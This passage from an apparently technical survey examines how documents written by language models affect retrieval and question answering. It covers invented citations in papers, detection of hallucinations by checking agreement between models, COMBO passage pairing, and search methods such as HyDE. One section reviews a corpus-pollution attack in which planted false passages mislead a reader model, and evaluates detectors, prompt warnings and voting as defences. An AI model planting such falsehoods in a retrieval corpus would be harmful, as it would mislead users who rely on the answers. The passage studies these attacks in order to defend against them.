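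The journalists chose the questions, so nine citations in a dozen or so answers does not measure how often Grokipedia is cited in ordinary use. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn't the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk's Grokipedia* reports that Google's AI tools, Perplexity and Microsoft's assistant have cited it too, though it was still a minor source. Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the marketing-software company Ahrefs counted 356,200 AI citations for Grokipedia and 24.9 million for Wikipedia, or about one for every 70. Grokipedia probably matters most on subjects that few other pages cover, where an assistant has less to compare it with.

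### Invented references in scientific papers

References are easier to study than most claims because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and from PubMed Central, a library of published biomedical papers. They searched for each title in large bibliographic databases and then in Google Scholar.

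Some titles have always failed to match, because of typing errors or obscure sources. Zhao and colleagues used the failure rate from before language models came into wide use as a baseline and counted only the excess. The measurements of web text cannot subtract existing human errors in this way. By August 2025, the excess ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv to 1.91% on SSRN. The researchers estimate that there were 146,932 invented references across the four collections in all of 2025.

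The baseline method can't show which references are invented, or prove that a model invented them. But arXiv papers whose writing showed more signs of AI use also had more unmatched references. Most affected papers had only a few, which looks more like authors accepting a chatbot's suggestions without checking them than like wholesale fabrication.

The researchers then followed the references through the stages of publication:

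1. Moderators at arXiv reject some weak manuscripts before they appear, but an estimated 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted there got through.
2. Of the invented references in 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in PubMed Central, 85.3% were still there in the published version.
3. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it knows only from other papers' reference lists. A growing number of these entries match no real publication.

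The third step is the most worrying, because someone who looks up an invented reference may now find what seems to be confirmation. But two authors who ask similar models similar questions could independently receive the same invented title, so a shared title doesn't prove that one copied from the other.

The audit may also miss the invented references that have spread furthest. Zhao and colleagues counted a title as real if Google Scholar consistently showed several papers citing it, and a widely cited invented title could meet that test.

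*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a smaller study, checked suspicious references in computing education papers by hand and confirmed that 30, across 14 papers, were fabricated. One had the title and venue of a real paper but listed the wrong authors, all prominent in the field. A check of titles alone, like Zhao and colleagues', would miss it. At the field's main American conference, confirmed cases rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

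Experts on language models make the same mistake. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three leading language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of them came from the most recent conference.

### Whether the web has become less accurate

Of these researchers, only Dolezal and colleagues tested whether errors became more common on the web as machine-written text spread. They used GPT-4o-mini to pick out up to five checkable claims from each website in a subsample, and 50 people looked for evidence for and against the claims. The researchers compared each month's share of refuted claims with that month's amount of machine-written text. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.19) and could easily be due to chance. About three-quarters of the American adults they surveyed had expected errors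 to become more common as machine-written text spread.

The test was small. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* reports that each person checked five articles, for a total of roughly 250 websites. It also notes that the method catches only clearly refutable claims, not vague or unverifiable ones. Spread over 33 months, the 250 websites come to fewer than eight a month, or at most about 38 claims, so one more false claim would raise a month's error rate by at least 2.6 percentage points.

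The effect to look for may be smaller than that, because people publish errors too. If machine-written pages make up a share $m$ of new pages and replace human-written ones, and the two kinds have error rates $e_M$ and $e_H$, the overall error rate changes by

$$\Delta = m\,(e_M - e_H)$$

If machine-written pages made up 35% of the web and had an error rate 5 percentage points higher than the pages they replaced, the web's overall error rate would rise by only 1.75 points, or less than one extra false claim a month in this sample. Comparing the error rates of machine-written and human-written pages on the same subjects would be a more sensitive test.

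## How well the countermeasures work

A system's designer can keep a false document from reaching the reader model, help the model discount it, or use generated text only to find real sources. All three approaches can raise accuracy, but the size of the gain and the resources required vary widely.

### Choosing a document before reading

A generator can write several documents for a question and pass on only the best one. Chen and colleagues tried this with CONNER, their framework for scoring generated text. ChatGPT wrote five documents per question by random sampling, and the reader received the one with the highest total score:

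$$Q(q,k) = \gamma_1 S_{\text{fact}} + \gamma_2 S_{\text{rel}} + \gamma_3 S_{\text{coh}} + \gamma_4 S_{\text{info}}$$

The four $S$ terms are document $k$'s scores for factuality, relevance to question $q$, coherence and informativeness, and the weights $\gamma$ set how much each score counts.

Helpfulness, which measures how much a document raises the probability of the right answer, rose by 43%, from 0.146 to 0.209. The share of valid answers rose only from 43.5% to 44.3%, or about four more answers if the test used the same 500 questions as the main experiment. Helpfulness can rise without changing the answer. For example, a better document may raise the right answer's probability from 5% to 15% while a wrong answer is still the most likely, at 60%.

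The factuality score also requires a search for evidence on every sentence of all five documents. A system that has already fetched that evidence could give it to the reader directly. Using CONNER to choose the example documents in the generator's prompt takes less work, because the scoring happens once, before any user asks a question. Picking the best eight of 30 examples raised the supported share of ChatGPT's text from 85.8% to 87.7%.

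Chen, Li and Yan (2024), in *FlexiQA*, had a model choose between generated and retrieved text:

1. GPT-3.5 judges whether the answer to the question changes over time, as it does for where the next Olympic Games will be held.
2. If it does, the system uses a passage that DPR retrieves from Wikipedia.
3. If it doesn't, InstructGPT writes a document as well, and GPT-3.5 scores both texts for factuality and relevance and picks one.
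4. InstructGPT answers from the chosen text.

The table compares exact match for this procedure and three simpler ones.

| What InstructGPT read | Natural Questions, time-sensitive | Natural Questions, other | TriviaQA, all | WebQuestions, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR passage | 22.0 | 30.3 | 55.7 | 21.5 |
| Its own document (GenRead) | 17.6 | 29.7 | 59.0 | 24.8 |
| Both | 17.0 | 29.6 | 59.3 | 20.9 |
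| The one GPT-3.5 chose (FlexiQA) | 21.9 | 33.6 | 60.5 | 25.1 |

Reading both texts was rarely better than reading the generated one alone, as expected from a reader that tends to follow generated text. Choosing one text worked better, especially on Natural Questions. GPT-3.5 scores factuality without looking anything up, so it can miss errors it would also make, but comparing two texts that disagree may be easier than judging one alone.

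The benefit of sending time-sensitive questions to search is harder to judge. The Natural Questions answer key and DPR's copy of Wikipedia both date from 2018, so retrieval gets credit for outdated answers. In real use, searching helps only if the search collection is more recent than the model. On the time-sensitive part of WebQuestions, FlexiQA scored 11.3, GenRead 9.9 and retrieval 14.1. These scores are consistent with a set of 71 questions, which would mean FlexiQA answered one more correctly than GenRead and two fewer than retrieval.

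### Checking for agreement

Invented details often change when a model writes about the same subject again. SelfCheckGPT uses this to find hallucinations by comparing a response with others from the same model, but it can miss errors that the model makes every time. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) presents FINCH-ZK, a system designed to catch more of these errors by drawing the comparison texts from several models. It needs no search tool.

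FINCH-ZK rewords the prompt in various ways and collects, in its standard version, ten responses from different models. A judge model then compares each sentence $b$ of the original text with each response $s_j$. It gives 0 if the response supports the sentence, 1 if it contradicts it and 0.5 if it does neither. The sentence's score is a weighted average:

$$\text{score}(b) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, \text{score}(b, s_j)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

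The weight $w_j$ reflects how reliable each response is. Another model then rewrites the suspicious sentences.

Goel and colleagues tested detection on FELM, a collection of 847 questions and model responses in which people marked the errors. In the table, precision is the share of flagged responses that contained an error, and recall is the share of erroneous responses that the system flagged. F1 combines the two.

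| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 73.7 | 53.5 | 62.0 |
| FINCH-ZK, comparison texts from one model | 77.2 | 51.8 | 62.0 |
| FINCH-ZK | 83.8 | 53.2 | 65.1 |
| FINCH-ZK with Llama 4 Scout as judge | 72.5 | 80.5 | 76.3 |

Using several models reduced false alarms but caught hardly any more errors, and almost half of the faulty responses still passed. Replacing the judge made a much bigger difference. Llama 4 Scout caught four in five faulty responses but raised more false alarms. Anyone building such a check should probably put more effort into choosing the judge than into adding models.

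These checks take far more computation than simply answering. On a set of graduate-level science questions, detecting errors with ten responses took 36 times as much, and correcting them as well raised this to 40 times. Using three responses and judging all the sentences at once reduced the computation for detection to eight times that of simply answering.

One example in the paper closely resembles a GenRead document. Asked for a short passage about the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, a model wrote that he received his doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley. FINCH-ZK flagged the sentence and correctly changed the university to Brandeis. It then expanded the passage and rated all 12 parts of the new version accurate, including a statement that Lamport "is currently" at Microsoft Research, although he had retired in January 2025. Models trained at around the same time are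 likely to share an outdated fact like this, so comparing their answers won't expose it.

The formula has the same weakness. If nine of ten equally weighted responses repeat a misconception and one contradicts it, the sentence scores 0.1, close to the 0 it would score if none contradicted it. Goel and colleagues warn that agreement can reinforce errors that models share.

Retrieval changes which errors a consistency check can catch. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) separates questions that a model gets wrong however the prompt is phrased from those whose answers vary with the phrasing. Adding retrieval moved many questions from the first group to the second, and a smaller number the other way, because differently worded prompts retrieved different documents. Errors that vary are easier to detect, but correct answers can also vary when the retrieved documents differ, so a system that rejects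 every inconsistent answer would also reject some correct ones.

### Pairing generated and retrieved passages

A system that gives its reader both retrieved and generated passages can also show it which ones support the same answer. Zhang and colleagues, who hand-checked InstructGPT's passages, built a method called COMBO on this idea. It assumes that retrieved passages are true but may be irrelevant, and that generated passages are relevant but may be false. An answer supported by one passage of each kind is therefore probably right.

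For a generated passage $l_i$ and a retrieved passage $r_j$, COMBO estimates the probability that both contain correct evidence for question $Q$ (written $\vDash Q$). This splits into two factors:

$$P(l_i \vDash Q,\ r_j \vDash Q) = P(r_j \vDash Q)\; P(l_i \vDash Q \mid r_j \vDash Q)$$

The first factor is the evidentiality score, the probability that the retrieved passage contains the evidence. The second is the consistency score, the probability that the generated passage also contains it if the retrieved one does. Two small classifiers estimate these scores.

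The classifiers needed labelled examples, and none existed, so Zhang and colleagues derived the labels from the behaviour of a Fusion-in-Decoder reader. A retrieved passage counts as evidence if removing it turns the reader's right answer into a wrong one. To label a pair, they ran the reader on four sets of passages and looked for two patterns of answers:

| What the reader received | Consistent pair | Conflicting pair |
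|---|---|---|
| All ten retrieved passages | Right | Right |
| All except $r_j$ | Wrong | Wrong |
| All ten, plus $l_i$ | Right | Wrong |
| All except $r_j$, plus $l_i$ | Right | Wrong |

The generated passage can replace the retrieved one when the two are consistent, but when they conflict, it causes the reader model to answer incorrectly when it would otherwise be right.

When a user asks a question, COMBO scores all 100 possible pairs of ten generated and ten retrieved passages. A pair scores zero if its evidentiality is 0.5 or less, and otherwise gets its consistency score. A standard matching algorithm then uses every passage exactly once and makes the total score as high as possible. Suppose there are only two passages of each kind, with these scores:

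| | Retrieved 1 | Retrieved 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Generated 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Taking the best pair first (0.9) leaves a very poor one (0.1), for a total of 1.0. The algorithm chooses the other two pairs, which total 1.5. COMBO then gives the pairs to the reader, starting with the best. Within each pair, the generated passage comes before the retrieved one, and a label marks each passage as generated or retrieved.

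The table shows exact match with a 770-million-parameter reader. ChatGPT wrote the generated passages for HotpotQA, and InstructGPT wrote the others.

| What the reader received | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages | 46.7 | 61.9 | 48.1 | 59.9 |
| Generated passages | 40.3 | 67.8 | 51.5 | 42.6 |
| Both, simply merged | 52.7 | 74.2 | 51.1 | 61.6 |
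| Both, in random pairs | 53.3 | 74.2 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Both, paired by COMBO | 54.2 | 74.6 | 53.0 | 61.6 |

COMBO beat simple merging by an average of 1.3 points on the first three question sets and made no difference on HotpotQA, whose questions need several pieces of evidence. Random pairing accounts for about 0.4 of the 1.3 points. The larger gain came from using both kinds of passage, since simple merging beat retrieval alone by an average of 7.1 points on the same three sets.

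In the small group of questions with the most conflict, COMBO scored 61.0 and retrieval alone scored 61.8. COMBO got roughly six more answers right than merging and one fewer than retrieval alone. Zhang and colleagues write that COMBO still improves on retrieval when the conflict rate is high, but these figures don't support that.

The label and the fixed order may help as much as the matching. Shuffling the two passages within each pair lowered exact match on the Natural Questions development set by 1.5 points, more than any other change the researchers tried. Replacing the matching algorithm with a simpler one lowered it by 0.7 points. With a fixed order, the reader can learn during training that the second passage is safer.

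COMBO has trouble with obscure topics, where hallucination is most likely. The search may find no evidence, in which case every pair should score zero and the pairing becomes random. Its classifiers also make mistakes; they agreed with people on 78% of 150 pairs. COMBO keeps every passage, so false ones still reach the reader model. Training that model takes about 27% more time and 23% more memory than with simple merging.

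Corpus pollution undermines COMBO's first assumption, that retrieved text is true. A false passage from the web could agree with a false generated passage, and COMBO might then rank that pair first.

### Defences for a polluted corpus

Pan and colleagues tested several defences in their pollution experiment, in which some retrieved passages are machine-written. The first was a detector for machine-written passages. They trained one version on passages from the same experiment and another on GPT-3's introductions to Wikipedia topics. They measured each version by AUROC, the probability, as a percentage, that it scores a random machine-written passage higher than a random human-written one. A perfect detector scores 100, and random guessing scores 50.

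The other two defences work on the reader. One adds a warning to the prompt that "a minor portion of the passages may be designed to mislead you". The other divides the passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately and takes a majority vote. The table gives their exact match scores on Natural Questions. The paper's caption labels the undefended reader as Fusion-in-Decoder, but the scores are those of GPT-3.5 with DPR.

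| Kind of planted falsehood | Detector, same kind of data | Detector, other data | No defence | Warning | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document arguing for a false answer | 99.7 | 64.8 | 30.1 | 32.5 | 33.3 |
| False answer edited into a real article | 91.4 | 50.7 | 27.3 | 25.5 | 30.7 |
| False answer restated ten times | 99.8 | 52.6 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 29.0 |

The detector worked very well on the kind of text it was trained on. When it was trained on other text, it performed close to chance on two of the three kinds. Commercial detectors have improved since 2023, but even a filter that removed every machine-written passage would discard true passages along with false ones.

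The warning helped with one kind of falsehood, made no difference with another and reduced the number of right answers with the third by about 28 out of 1,500. The warning didn't identify which passages were false, so the model may have discounted true ones.

Voting was the only defence of the reader that helped every time. GPT-3.5 scored 37.1 with a clean corpus, and voting recovered between 34% and 46% of the drop caused by false passages. A false passage can sway only the answer from its own group of passages, which limits the damage. Some of the gain might come from voting itself rather than from resistance to falsehoods, because the comparison doesn't include a voting score for the clean corpus. Voting requires a separate call to the model for each group.

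Pan and colleagues also tried giving the reader more passages to dilute the false ones. This made little difference and sometimes increased the loss, probably because readers rely on the few passages that best match the question, and false passages can be among them.

The experiment tested the detector, the warning and voting only against deliberate falsehoods, so it didn't measure their effect on hallucinated documents, which could be different. A detector can learn the obvious style of ten restatements of one sentence, but a background document looks like an ordinary encyclopedia entry. A warning about passages "designed to mislead" doesn't describe unintentional errors. If the same model writes the documents and votes on the answers, its votes may repeat its errors.

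### Using the document only to search

A generated document can also help to find real ones and then play no part in the answer. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, introduced this idea as HyDE, short for Hypothetical Document Embeddings. A model writes one or more documents that answer the question, and a neural retriever turns each into a vector. HyDE averages the vectors of $N$ documents with that of the question:

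$$\hat{v}_q = \frac{f(q) + f(\hat{d}_1) + \dots + f(\hat{d}_N)}{N+1}$$

Here $f$ is the retriever's encoder, $q$ is the question and $\hat{d}_1$ to $\hat{d}_N$ are the generated documents. The system searches for the real passages whose vectors best match $\hat{v}_q$ and leaves the generated documents out of the results.

HyDE works because a document resembles another document more than a question does. With the unsupervised version of Contriever, it raised the ranking score on a 2019 set of web-search questions from 44.5 to 61.3. The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 100 and gives more credit for relevant passages near the top of the first ten results. Gao and colleagues expect false details to do little harm because the encoder loses them when it compresses the document. Their results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it separately. The generator's quality also matters.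 With a version of Contriever trained on relevant search results, InstructGPT's documents raised the score from 62.1 to 67.4, but FLAN-T5's lowered it to 60.2.

*Query2doc* (Wang, Yang and Wei, 2023) adapted the idea for BM25, which matches words. It adds the generated document to the question, which it repeats five times so that the document's words don't outweigh it. On the same 2019 questions, this raised BM25's score from 51.2 to 66.2. Searching with the document alone scored 48.7, worse than searching with the question alone.

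For a question about who sings the theme song of the television series *Monk*, the generated document correctly named Randy Newman but said the song had been the theme since the series began in 2002. The programme adopted it in 2003. GenRead would pass that mistake to the reader model. In Query2doc, the mistake only adds a few words to a search, and the words "Randy Newman" lead to the right page. Query2doc is slower, however. A BM25 search took 16 milliseconds without a generated document and 177 with one, and writing the document took more than two seconds.

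A wrong central fact could do more damage. For example, a search that used InstructGPT's false passage about *The Andy Griffith Show* might return accurate pages about Walter Brennan instead of the actor who played Floyd. In *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025) measured how much a gap in the model's knowledge matters. They first asked Llama 3 8B each question directly to see whether it could answer it. The table shows how much the model's Query2doc-style documents changed nDCG@10.

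| Question set | BM25, answer unknown | BM25, answer known | Contriever, answer unknown | Contriever, answer known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | +7.4 | +9.4 | −2.3 | +2.5 |
| TriviaQA | +3.2 | +3.9 | −1.9 | +0.3 |
| MS MARCO (web searches) | −1.1 | +4.0 | −14.1 | −8.2 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | +1.6 | +1.1 | −10.0 | −1.9 |

Generated documents usually helped less, or did more harm, when the model didn't know the answer. But on Natural Questions, BM25 gained 7.4 points in those cases. Even a document with the wrong answer can supply useful words about the subject, and BM25 depends on those more than Contriever does. On MS MARCO, Abe and colleagues found that rewording the question was safer than writing a document when the model didn't know the answer, perhaps because rewording requires less knowledge.

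Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, asked whether these documents are really hypothetical. They used HyDE and Query2doc to find evidence for checking claims, with seven models generating the documents. They also used GPT-4o-mini, one of the seven, to check whether each document contained a sentence that followed from the gold evidence, which people had identified as correct. If it did, the generator may have learned the evidence in training, which the researchers call knowledge leakage.

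The table shows GPT-4o-mini's scores on FEVER, whose evidence comes from Wikipedia, and SciFact, whose evidence comes from scientific abstracts. Each score is the average percentage of the gold evidence that appeared in the top five results.

| Claims and method | No document, all claims | With document, all claims | Document contained gold evidence | Document did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, HyDE | 26.8 | 37.3 | 40.0 | 23.4 |
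| FEVER, Query2doc | 31.0 | 36.4 | 40.5 | 23.8 |
| SciFact, HyDE | 55.1 | 61.2 | 68.4 | 50.8 |
| SciFact, Query2doc | 51.2 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 45.9 |

Gains were consistent only for claims whose documents already contained gold evidence, which made up 53% to 84% of claims in these four rows. Scores for the other claims were usually below the ordinary search's average. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the method may be less useful for obscure or new facts than its benchmark scores suggest.

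This doesn't prove that the generated text made searches worse for the remaining claims. The comparison gives a score for ordinary search only across all claims together, and claims on which a model has no information are probably harder to search for anyway. A fair test would run the ordinary search on each group separately. The result is still discouraging for anyone who hopes to use HyDE against hallucination, because the clearest gains came where the model already had the facts.

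Some newer methods try to clean the generated text before the search. *GOLFer* (2025) filters hallucinations out of documents written by smaller models, and *Tracing and Taming Hallucinated Terms via Subsequence-Association Filtering and Breadth-Aware Selection* (2026) filters out individual invented terms. Other methods run an ordinary search first and have the model write its document from the results, so it doesn't rely only on what it learned in training.

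Even a perfect search doesn't guarantee a true answer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of systems in which models search and reason in several steps, cites a study of legal research tools that hallucinated up to 33% of the time despite searching real documents. The survey also warns that a false claim written at one step can become the basis for the next search. HyDE keeps its generated document away from the reader model only if the system discards it, and an agent that keeps all its earlier text in its context may not discard it.

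### Declining to write and labelling what is written

A generator that detects a gap in its knowledge could decline to write a document. In a short-answer experiment by Kalai and colleagues, models that answered twice and abstained when the answers differed gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. GenRead can avoid part of that loss by running a search instead of abstaining. The system could write two documents and search only when they support different answers.

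If the documents disagree on a share $d$ of questions, and on those questions search leads to a right answer at rate $s$ and generation at rate $g$, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = d\,(s - g)$$

If $d$ were 30%, $s$ 40% and $g$ 20%, which are invented values, accuracy would rise by six percentage points, and the system would search for fewer than a third of the questions. The system would still miss any falsehood that appears in both documents, such as the name of a mayor who has left office. Sending time-sensitive questions straight to search, as FlexiQA does, would cover some of those cases.

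Labels are easiest to apply inside the system that writes the document, because the text's origin is already recorded there. GenRead's zero-shot prompt doesn't pass this information on to the reader. COMBO does, and its accuracy drops after shuffling, which suggests that a trained reader can use the information well. A reader without such training might not, since Pan and colleagues' warning had mixed results.

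Once someone publishes the document, the label has to stay with it. A visible notice is easy to leave out, and Allaham and Diakopoulos found none on the 200 machine-written pages they checked. A developer can instead use a secret key to slightly favour certain word choices, creating a watermark that a program with the key can detect. Rewording the text tends to weaken the watermark, and people who run a downloadable model on their own computers can leave it out.

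A watermark also marks both true and false documents, so a search engine that ranked all marked pages lower would hide some good ones. A more useful label would give the date of the model's training data and indicate whether the model had retrieved any sources. A search system could then give less weight to an undated, unsourced page about a current mayor without rejecting a sourced page about Mozart.
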